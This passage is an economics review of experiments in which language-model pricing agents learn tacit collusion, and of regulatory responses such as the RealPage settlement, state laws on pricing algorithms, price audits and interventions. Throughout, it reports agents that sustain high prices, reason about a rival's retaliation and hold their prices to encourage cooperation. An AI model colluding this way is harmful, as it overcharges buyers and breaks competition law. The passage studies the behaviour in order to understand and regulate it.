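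A summary keeps the rival's average price but loses the order of events. Suppose an agent charged 1.90 in ten periods, and its rival charged 1.90 in nine of them and 1.60 in the other. The full list shows whether the low price came just after the agent's own price cut and so might have been a punishment. The summary shows only an average rival price of 1.87. The agent can still learn from the summary which prices have been profitable, but not how its rival reacts.

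The length of the history mattered less. When agents saw only the last five periods in full, the index was 1.13, slightly above the monopoly level. Five periods are enough for an agent to see a price cut and the response to it.

The form of the agent's answer also made little difference. Prices stayed at about the monopoly level whether the agent chose from a list of 21 prices or gave a probability for each and the program drew one. But when the researchers combined probabilities, summaries and hidden prices and asked for a decision only every 50 periods, the index fell to 0.14, the lowest they recorded.

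The agents' notes changed along with the prices. Bichler and colleagues searched them for words about a rival's reactions, price wars, signals, keeping prices high and undercutting. With the standard prompt, 98 percent of notes contained at least one of these themes. The share fell to 82 percent with summaries and 45 percent with hidden prices. With both changes, it was 6 percent for agents that chose a price from the list and 3 percent for those that stated probabilities. These agents instead wrote about which of their own prices had done well. Of 66 matches checked, 58 expressed the theme. The notes may not reflect how the model arrived at its price, but they are consistent with agents no longer considering a rival's response when the prompt doesn't show one.

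The contrast was sharper in a winner-takes-all market with a unit cost of 0.10 and a highest price of 0.36. Agents that saw every period and their rival's prices charged 0.32 on average, which gave the firms 85 percent of the gains from trade. Agents that worked from summaries without rival prices, and changed their price probabilities every 25 or 50 periods, ended up charging 0.113, which left 95 percent of the gains to the buyers. The same model can therefore produce nearly opposite outcomes in the same market, but the agents differed in several ways at once, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of observability.

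### A missing price that sales give away

Removing the rival's price from the prompt does not always remove it from the data. In the logit market, an agent's sales depend only on the two prices. An agent that charges p and sells q could work out its rival's price r from

r = 2 − 0.25 ln[e^((2 − p)/0.25) × (1/q − 1) − 1]

Arslan and colleagues print a line of history from a run with hidden prices, in which the agent charged 1.47 and sold 0.491 units. The formula gives a rival price of 1.49, and the closest allowed price is 1.50. An agent could notice a rival's price cut without knowing the formula, because if its sales dropped while it kept its price at 1.47, the rival must have charged less.

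Demand in the experiments by Bichler and colleagues also had no random shocks, so the agents' sales contained the same evidence. In principle, hiding prices should have had little effect on monitoring, yet the price index fell from 0.97 to 0.56. The agents probably often failed to draw the inference from their sales, or did not think about their rival at all. Some pairs might have done better at this than others, which could explain the wide spread between runs. A more capable model could make more use of its sales data, and hiding prices would then lower the prices it charges by less.

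Random demand would make the inference unreliable for any model. Suppose both sellers charge 1.80, and the number of customers varies by up to 10 percent up or down. If the rival cuts its price to 1.75, the agent loses about 8 percent of its sales, which weak demand could easily explain. If the rival cuts to 1.65, the agent loses about 25 percent, which is more than weak demand could explain. The agents in the noisy Cournot market faced this problem, but none of the experiments by Keppo, Bichler, Arslan and their colleagues combined hidden prices with random demand.

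The closest substitute is an extension of the persistent-partners experiment, in which untrained language models set the prices themselves. Each agent saw its own last 30 rounds and played for 500. Some agents kept the same partner, while others changed partners every round within a group of four. With hidden prices, the prompt also left out the hint that an agent's sales rise when its competitor charges more. The profit gains over the last 100 rounds were:

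| Model | Rival's price | Same partner | New partner every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hidden | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, repeated | Hidden | 0.48 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Hidden | 0.73 | 0.19 |
| Mistral-7B | Hidden | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| OLMo-2-7B | Hidden | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Shown | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, repeated | Shown | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Shown | 0.83 | 0.74 |

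When prices were hidden, both Qwen models earned much more if they kept the same partner, in all 24 pairs of runs. Arslan and colleagues had expected only a small difference for the 7B model, because an agent that can infer its partner's strategy during play, like those of Weis and colleagues, might not need a permanent partner.

For an agent that changes partners, sales at a given price depend on which rival it meets. If it cannot see the rival's price, this variation looks like random demand, and the agent cannot use its sales to track any one rival. To test whether histories that mixed different rivals lowered profits, Arslan and colleagues showed these agents only their earlier rounds with their current partner. The 7B model's profit gain rose from 0.04 to 0.25, about halfway to the 0.48 for agents with a permanent partner. The records shown were also older, so the test cannot separate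 the effect of mixing rivals from that of outdated information.

The table also qualifies the result for Gemini. With a permanent partner, the 7B model earned about as much with hidden prices as with visible ones, and the 14B model earned only somewhat less. However, the 7B model's gain was never far above the 0.38 that random prices would have produced, so it may have colluded little even when prices were visible.

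Mistral and OLMo priced high whether or not they kept the same partners. Arslan and colleagues did not test whether these two models responded to their surroundings, so the models' high profits may reflect a fixed preference for high numbers. The researchers did run such a test on the 14B Qwen model with visible prices, pairing it with a rival that always charged the Nash price. The model ended up close to that price in all four runs, so its high prices against a copy of itself depended on what the copy did.

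### One agent holds the price, another undercuts it

Bichler and colleagues paired differently configured agents in the winner-takes-all market and found that high prices can last even if one seller regularly undercuts the other. The first agent saw the full history, including its rival's prices. The second worked from a summary and stated price probabilities every period. When both could see rival prices, the first agent charged the maximum of 0.36 in each of the last 100 periods. The second charged the same price two thirds of the time and one step less in the remaining periods, when it won the whole market. The second agent collected 66 percent of the profit, and buyers paid 0.356 on average.

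The researchers then hid the first agent's prices from the second. The second agent could no longer price exactly one step below the first, but it learned from its own sales that it could still sell at fairly high prices. The first agent repeatedly raised its price to the top, lost its customers, and dropped its price for a while to win them back. The average market price fell to 0.26, still far above the cost of 0.10, and the second agent's share of the profit rose to 71 percent.

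Hiding prices lowered the market price here without making the market competitive. The uninformed agent could earn well above the competitive level because its better-informed rival kept returning to a high price. Keppo and colleagues' uninformed agent did not, because its rival stopped trying to raise the price after a few attempts. But Bichler and colleagues ran each mixed market only once, and similar pairs can behave very differently. In two other runs, four agents with full histories all ended at the maximum price, while three such agents kept undercutting one another and then raising prices again. In markets with one full-history agent and two agents of the other kind, prices fell almost to the competitive level whether or not those two saw their rivals' prices.

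Lee found a similar division of roles with many more runs. In September 2026, he or she tested the cheapest current models from four companies in a logit market with four sellers, with reasoning switched off or set to its minimum. Every agent saw all four prices, and each combination of models played 20 runs of 200 periods. Sellers had a strong incentive to undercut. If all four charged the monopoly price of 2.05, each would earn 0.20, but a seller that cut its price to 1.50 would earn 0.34 and push each of the others down to 0.08.

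Four copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 reached a profit gain of 79 percent, and four copies of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reached 72 percent. DeepSeek's model reached 24 percent. GPT-5-nano gained nothing because its prices drifted above the monopoly level and never settled. GPT-5-mini similarly overshot in the experiment by Keppo and colleagues. Every agent had the same data, so differences in monitoring cannot explain these results.

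In mixed markets, Gemini opened with the highest price and tended to pull the others' prices up. It also earned the least of the three models that colluded, because the others charged a few cents less. Once a market had settled, Gemini answered a new price cut with a cut of its own only about one time in five, even though it could see every cut.

### Restraint without much punishment

Lee's result suggests that language-model agents can sustain high prices with little punishment, as long as their rivals undercut only slightly. An agent might avoid cutting its price because it expects retaliation, even if its rival would rarely retaliate. Bichler and colleagues found that agents with full histories often wrote in their notes that a profitable price cut might lead the rival to lower its prices later, and sometimes decided against the cut for that reason. This expectation could come from the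 model's training text and have no basis in the market at hand.

Few studies test punishment directly. Bichler and colleagues did not force an agent to cut its price, and they point out that some of the high prices they observed could break down if one agent undercut the other. Arslan and colleagues did force price cuts on the 7B Qwen agents with visible prices, and corrected for ordinary competitive responses as in their main experiment. The agents appeared to punish price cuts under one version of the correction, but under another they appeared to react less strongly than an ordinary competitor would. It is therefore unclear whether these agents collude in Harrington's sense or only expect price cuts to end badly.

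If restraint depends on such expectations, a rival that does not share them should be able to undermine it, and the evidence mostly supports this. In the logit market, a Gemini agent with full history and visible prices reached a price index of 1.11 against a copy of itself (three runs), but only 0.04 against a learner that calculates what every price would have earned (five runs). In a single run of the winner-takes-all market, another learner of this kind stayed one or two steps below the Gemini agent's high price for 200 periods and collected 71 percent of the profit, until the agent stopped holding its high price and both prices fell.

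Keppo and colleagues paired their DeepSeek agent with Q-learners that had already trained against each other. Over 1,000 rounds the two never settled on a stable price. At the end, the lower of the two prices averaged 2 percent above the Nash level if the Q-learner had stopped learning and 8 percent above if it was still learning. The DeepSeek agent's notes show that it held its price steady to encourage cooperation. The Q-learner did not respond and kept changing its price, so the DeepSeek agent eventually lowered its price to stay competitive. The two failed to cooperate even though both saw every price.

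Language-model agents can profit without high prices when they compete against slower learners. Bichler and colleagues had a Gemini agent compete against four standard learners that were still exploring. The agent saw only summaries of its own results, yet it earned 71 to 72 percent of the profit over 2,000 periods, mostly by charging less than the others. A firm therefore has a reason to adopt such an agent even where collusion is impossible. Once its competitors have adopted language models too, the outcome depends on how the firms set up their prompts.

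### Instructions as well as information

A prompt can also change prices without changing what an agent observes. When Keppo and colleagues told two patient GPT-5-mini agents to avoid tacit collusion, the average price fell from 2.31 to 1.04, barely above the unit cost of 1. Two agents told to care only about current profit also charged about 1.05, although their prompt didn't mention collusion. Both prices were well below the one-shot equilibrium price of about 1.47. The agents apparently took both instructions as a reason to cut prices as far as they could, which reduced their own firms' profits.

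Instructions do not always work this way. Lee describes a 2026 experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which agents based on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose quantities in a two-firm market. A prompt that banned collusion did not reduce it, but an external enforcement mechanism did.

The models in all these experiments were small, inexpensive or no longer new, and they varied as much as the prompts did. Reasoning may also change the outcome. In one experiment with visible prices, two agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra both charged the maximum price and split the profit equally when reasoning was off. With a medium level of reasoning, the average market price fell only from 0.36 to about 0.34, but one agent took 96 percent of the profit. Bichler and colleagues ran each version once, so the change may be due to chance.

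## Rules on what pricing agents may see

A firm decides which data go into its pricing agent's prompt, but laws and marketplace rules affect which data it can get. Some rules hide prices from competitors, and others require sellers to publish them.

### Why authorities both fear and require visible prices

Merger regulators treat easily observed prices as a danger. The 2023 US merger guidelines listed observability among the factors that make coordination more likely, and counted software that tracks or predicts competitors' prices as a source of observability. The European Commission's 2004 guidelines on horizontal mergers similarly called for assessing whether firms could monitor one another well enough to notice a departure from shared terms. Both sets of guidelines apply Stigler's argument about secret discounts to mergers.

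Consumer policy, by contrast, often requires sellers to make prices easy to compare. A 1998 EU directive requires shops to show both the selling price and the price per unit of measurement, so that buyers can compare packets of different sizes. If buyers cannot compare prices, a seller gains little by undercutting competitors. Natural experiments support both views. The price of concrete rose when Denmark published it, while supermarket prices fell when Israeli supermarkets had to post them.

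Learning agents complicate both arguments. An agent that sees a rival's price can punish a price cut, as the merger guidelines assume. It can also calculate what it would have earned by cutting its own price. In simulations, this counterfactual feedback led sellers without memory to set competitive prices. A rule that hides rivals' prices prevents both the punishment and the calculation.

### The RealPage case

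RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US Justice Department sued it in August 2024 and later added six property managers as defendants. According to the department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), the software drew on competing landlords' rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy figures. Access to signed leases helps monitoring because they reveal secret price cuts that advertised rents can hide. If a landlord advertises a flat at $2,000 a month but privately offers one free month on a 12-month lease, the tenant pays an average of about $1,833 a month.

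The department also alleged that landlords had agreed to align their prices by using the same software. This allegation concerns a shared supplier, whereas most of the simulated sellers ran separate agents.

RealPage settled without admitting wrongdoing. The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) bars RealPage's software from using competing landlords' nonpublic data when it recommends a rent, with narrow exceptions. RealPage may still train its models on such data if they are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases. Even then, it may use competitors' rents only to train a model that predicts whether a tenant will renew after receiving an offer.

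Other terms make competitors' prices less alike without changing what landlords can monitor. A new building has no rental history, so the software borrows data or a demand curve from elsewhere. It can no longer use the same data or curve for competing landlords in one metropolitan area. The software allegedly would not recommend rents below a floor derived from competitors' rents, but could recommend rents above the matching ceiling. Landlords must now have the option of letting recommendations fall as far below the floor as they rise above the ceiling. These terms address, but do not eliminate, a problem like the one in Hansen, Misra and Pai's simulations, where sellers reached high prices because their choices moved together. Many landlords still rely on models trained on the same pool of old data.

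The settlement lets RealPage's software use public data on advertised rents, advertised discounts and availability, including what a landlord tells anyone who reasonably presents himself as a prospective renter. Lee Hepner of the American Economic Liberties Project objected, as Common Dreams reported, that "Fixing prices based on public data sets is still price fixing". Landlords may also enter data about their competitors, but RealPage may not train models on these entries or show them to other landlords. The American Antitrust Institute (AAI, 2026) asked the department how much of this data the software could use when recommending rents, and why that was consistent with the settlement's aims.

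The Justice Department received eight public comments and kept the settlement's terms, according to its *Response to Public Comments* (2026). A federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). It runs for seven years, although the department can end it after four. A group of states wants to pursue its own case, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. In October a court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million to renters in private lawsuits (Strupp 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*).

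Settlements with landlords differ slightly in which data they let pricing software use. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) explains that Pinnacle, a large apartment manager, would generally have to avoid outside software trained on other companies' data, however old. The department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) for another manager, Willow Bridge, states that information does not become nonpublic merely because a third party sells it by subscription. Few renters would pay for such a subscription, so the data can help landlords monitor each other without helping renters compare rents.

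The RealPage settlement restricts what the company can give to all its clients, so the closer match is Bichler and colleagues' experiment, which hid prices from both agents. That experiment probably still overstates the settlement's effect, because landlords can see one another's advertised rents. Keppo and colleagues present their own experiment as support for the theory behind the RealPage case, but it resembles the settlement less because it gave agents unequal access to data.

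### State laws and European guidance

California's AB 325 took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers every industry. The text in Counsel Stack's *California § 16729* (2025) makes it unlawful to use or distribute a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. A second provision forbids users and distributors of such an algorithm from coercing others into adopting its recommendations. A common pricing algorithm is any method that two or more parties use and that relies on competitors' data to influence a price, whether or not the data are public.

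Despite this broad definition, Mondaq's *California Passes Broad Limits on Common Pricing Algorithms* notes that a violation still requires a conspiracy or coercion, so the law may prohibit little that was legal before. The law may matter more in court, because a companion provision makes it easier for plaintiffs to get a case started, as Paul, Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms* explains. It probably would not cover two firms whose separately built agents learn to keep prices high, because the firms use no common algorithm and there is no conspiracy or coercion.

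New York's law covers only housing but requires less proof. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in October 2025, and it took effect that December, according to Dolgetta's *New York Bans Algorithmic Rent-Setting Tools* (2025). It applies to software with a "coordinating function", which includes collecting "historical or contemporaneous" prices, supply levels or lease dates from two or more separately owned or managed landlords and processing them by computer, as quoted in HSF Kramer's *New York's Prohibition on Algorithmic Rental Pricing Programs Goes Into Effect* (2025). The law treats a landlord who knowingly or recklessly follows such software's recommendations as having made an unlawful agreement, according to the subsection reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 340-B*.

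Because New York's law covers "historical" data, software that complies with the RealPage settlement by using year-old data could still break it. It is unclear whether the law covers public data, because a program that copies rents from a listings website may not be collecting them "from" landlords. Like California's law, New York's targets shared software and would not apply to a landlord's own agent that tracks competitors' advertisements.

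Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, firms can exchange sensitive information unlawfully even if they never contact each other, for example by feeding it into a shared pricing tool. The risk depends on how recent and detailed the data are, and on whether they are genuinely public, meaning that competitors and customers can get them equally easily. Data that only landlords have a reason to buy might not count as genuinely public. The Commission sets no fixed age at which data become harmless, but its 2011 guidelines gave the example of data older than several times the average contract length, which would mean several years for 12-month leases.

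### Old prices and average prices

A marketplace that publishes sellers' prices could delay them. A seller that cuts its price then profits for longer before its rivals find out. Take the logit market again, where a cut gains 0.075 per period and the punishment costs 0.114. If rivals learn of the cut after L periods and then punish it forever, cutting fails to pay when

δ^L ≥ 0.075/(0.075 + 0.114) ≈ 0.40

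With a discount factor δ of 0.95 per period, as in most of the simulations, a delay of more than 18 periods makes the price cut profitable. Real firms are more patient, and at a δ of 0.9 per year, collusion survives a delay of eight years. A 12-month rule would therefore do little to stop firms that plan ahead and can reliably identify old price cuts.

Delay probably hinders learning agents more than this calculation suggests. A Q-learner that undercuts is rewarded at once but punished only after passing through many other states. Unless its memory reaches back that far, it cannot connect the punishment to the undercutting. A language-model agent with a long price history in its prompt might connect them better.

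Delaying exact rival prices has an advantage over hiding them because old prices still provide counterfactual feedback. A seller that receives last month's rival prices can calculate which of its own prices would have earned the most that month. In principle, delay could therefore weaken punishment while helping agents discover profitable price cuts. Researchers would need to test this on agents with and without memory of past prices, because memory made counterfactual feedback much less effective in Asker and colleagues' simulations.

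The marketplace could instead publish only an average price. If one of four sellers cuts its price by 10 percent, the average falls by 2.5 percent, but rivals can't tell from it who made the cut. They therefore can't punish that seller alone, though Green and Porter showed that firms can still respond with a general price war. Averages are also less useful for counterfactual feedback, since a seller often needs to know the lowest rival price. Publishing only averages doesn't always hurt a cartel, since some cartels chose to share only totals.

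Delaying the release of data weakens agents' monitoring of each other if the delay hides a clear price cut, but Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom's result implies that releasing many unclear signals together in monthly batches may strengthen it.

None of these measures affects an agent that records only its own prices and profits.

### Partners and prominence

Marketplaces can influence such an agent more by changing which competitors it meets. Changing partners lowered prices in Arslan and colleagues' simulations, so an advertising exchange could vary which bidders compete in each auction. An online shop has less freedom, because all sellers of the same kettle compete for the same buyers.

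A marketplace also decides which offers buyers see first. Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023), in *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, used theory and simulated Q-learners to study rules that reward price cuts with more exposure. They found that such rules can benefit buyers and the platform, but when sellers use learning agents, the platform may need to consider past behaviour and treat sellers unequally to get these gains.

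A simple rule can be too weak to prevent collusion in the logit market. Suppose the platform shows buyers only the cheapest seller and picks one at random if prices are equal. Two colluding sellers would then charge about 1.80 and earn 0.28 each on average. A seller that cuts its price slightly takes the whole market and gains another 0.28, almost four times what the best cut gains when buyers see both offers. But the punishment is also harsher, because competition drives prices down to cost and profits to nearly zero. The patience needed for collusion (δ) therefore rises only from 0.4 to 0.5.

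A platform rule based on past prices can protect the seller that cuts its price first. For example, the platform might keep that seller in the prominent position until it raises its price again or a rival undercuts it by a wide margin. Rivals then can't easily punish the cut by matching it. In the logit market with δ at 0.95, a seller would profit from cutting if it could keep the prominent position for 14 periods before its profit fell to zero. Protecting the seller's position thus works like delaying detection of the cut, even though sellers can see every price throughout.

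Prominence helps an agent that does not observe rivals notice the benefit of a lower price in its own sales, even when demand is noisy. But the agent still has to try the lower price while its rival's price is high. In Asker and colleagues' winner-takes-all market, agents that updated their estimates only for the price they had charged still ended up with prices far above the competitive level. Showing one offer also gives buyers less choice, which matters when products differ.

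### What sellers can find out anyway

Rules on data sharing do little to hide prices that sellers must show to customers. A competitor can visit a shop's website as often as any buyer, and a marketplace cannot easily tell a shopper from a program that collects prices. The rules work better for discounts that a seller negotiates privately, such as a free month's rent.

A seller's own sales can also give away a rival's price when demand is steady, and a regulator cannot choose how random demand is.

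A platform could add random errors to the prices it publishes, which would hide brief price cuts better than lasting ones. Suppose the error in each daily price has a standard deviation of 0.10. A cut of 0.10 that lasts one day is hard to distinguish from an error. If the cut lasts 25 days, the standard deviation of the error in the average price falls to 0.02, and the cut becomes obvious.

How much noise in rivals' prices would cost honest sellers depends on the market. In the logit market, a seller that reads a rival's price of 1.47 as 1.60 would charge about 1.53 in response and lose only about 1 percent of its profit. Where the cheapest seller takes every customer, a seller that made the same mistake could lose all its sales for the day. Adding noise to sellers' own sales or profit figures would be riskier. It would slow every agent's learning, including learning that undercutting is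 profitable, and in Dou and colleagues' securities market, heavy payoff noise helped traders earn more than they would have in competition.

### Auditing prices instead of data

Regulators could avoid some of these problems by testing the prices themselves. They would need to do more than force a price cut and watch for retaliation, because agents that never observe their rivals would pass that test no matter how much they charged.

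*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes an audit based on calibrated regret, a measure closely related to swap regret. The seller's software records each price, the probability with which it chose that price, and the result. An auditor uses these records to estimate whether the seller could have earned more by systematically replacing one price with another. In the logit market, a seller that matches its rival at the monopoly price fails the audit because it would have earned more at 1.66, but it passes at the Nash price. The audit does not depend on why a price is high, so it catches high prices caused by either threats of punishment or failures to learn.

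The audit works only if sellers vary their prices, because the records contain no evidence about prices a seller never charged. This requirement could lower prices by itself, as a little randomness did for the sellers in Hansen, Misra and Pai's study.

The auditor needs more data when payoffs are noisier. If daily profit has a standard deviation of 0.10, a gain of 0.075 from a lower price equals three standard errors after about 16 trials. A seller that tries that price on 5 percent of days would take 320 days to complete 16 trials. With three times as much noise, the audit would need nine times as many days, or almost eight years.

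The auditor must also know the seller's costs. In the logit market, a seller whose true unit cost is 1 could claim a cost of 1.53, and the monopoly price would then look like its best response to a rival charging the same. An incompetent seller could also fail the audit without colluding, by charging too little. Failing is evidence that a seller is not maximising its own current profit, so a regulator would still need to find out why before imposing a penalty.

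### Warnings, damages and an extra seller

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, September 2026) tested three interventions that leave the agents' access to prices unchanged. Pairs of DeepSeek-V3.1 agents competed in the logit market for 300 periods and saw each other's past prices. Some agents were told in their prompt not to undermine profitability. Others were encouraged to try risky experiments and told that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Each combination had seven runs.

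In the first intervention, the prompt included a warning that the market was being monitored. The second subtracted expected damages from an agent's profit. These damages grew as the agent's overcharges accumulated and as prices rose above the Nash level. The agents saw the reduced profit but were not told why it was lower. In the third, another seller joined the market and charged a random price around 1.47 in each period. The table gives average prices over the last 50 periods, with the price index in brackets (0 at the Nash price and 1 at the monopoly price).

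| Intervention | Prompt to protect profitability | Prompt mentioning undercutting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 (0.57) | 1.40 (−0.17) |
| Warning | 1.58 (0.24) | 1.45 (−0.04) |
| Expected damages | 1.51 (0.08) | 1.43 (−0.09) |
| Random extra seller | 1.33 (−0.37) | 1.29 (−0.57) |

The warning reduced high prices, but six of the seven pairs told to protect profitability still charged more than the Nash price. The expected-damages penalty worked better, although by the end it took less than 5 percent of those agents' profits. Garra found no clear sign in the agents' written plans that they had recognised the penalty. Because it makes high prices less profitable for any agent that learns from its earnings, it could work whether or not the agent watches its rivals. But to calculate it, a real authority would have to estimate the Nash and monopoly prices, which would require the same cost data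 an auditor needs.

The extra seller had the largest effect, partly because it took customers away, so the index for that row uses a lower Nash price of 1.38. The agents ended up pricing below even that, but those with the prompt about undercutting had already priced below the Nash level without any intervention. The extra seller's random prices also made the agents' sales less predictable, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of noise from that of competition.

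Garra calls the results exploratory. The statistical tests compare the two prompts with each other, not each intervention with the untreated market. After the warning and the damages, the gap between the prompts was no longer statistically significant, but seven runs are too few to show that it had disappeared. An extra seller would also be the hardest of the three measures to introduce, because somebody would have to supply its goods.
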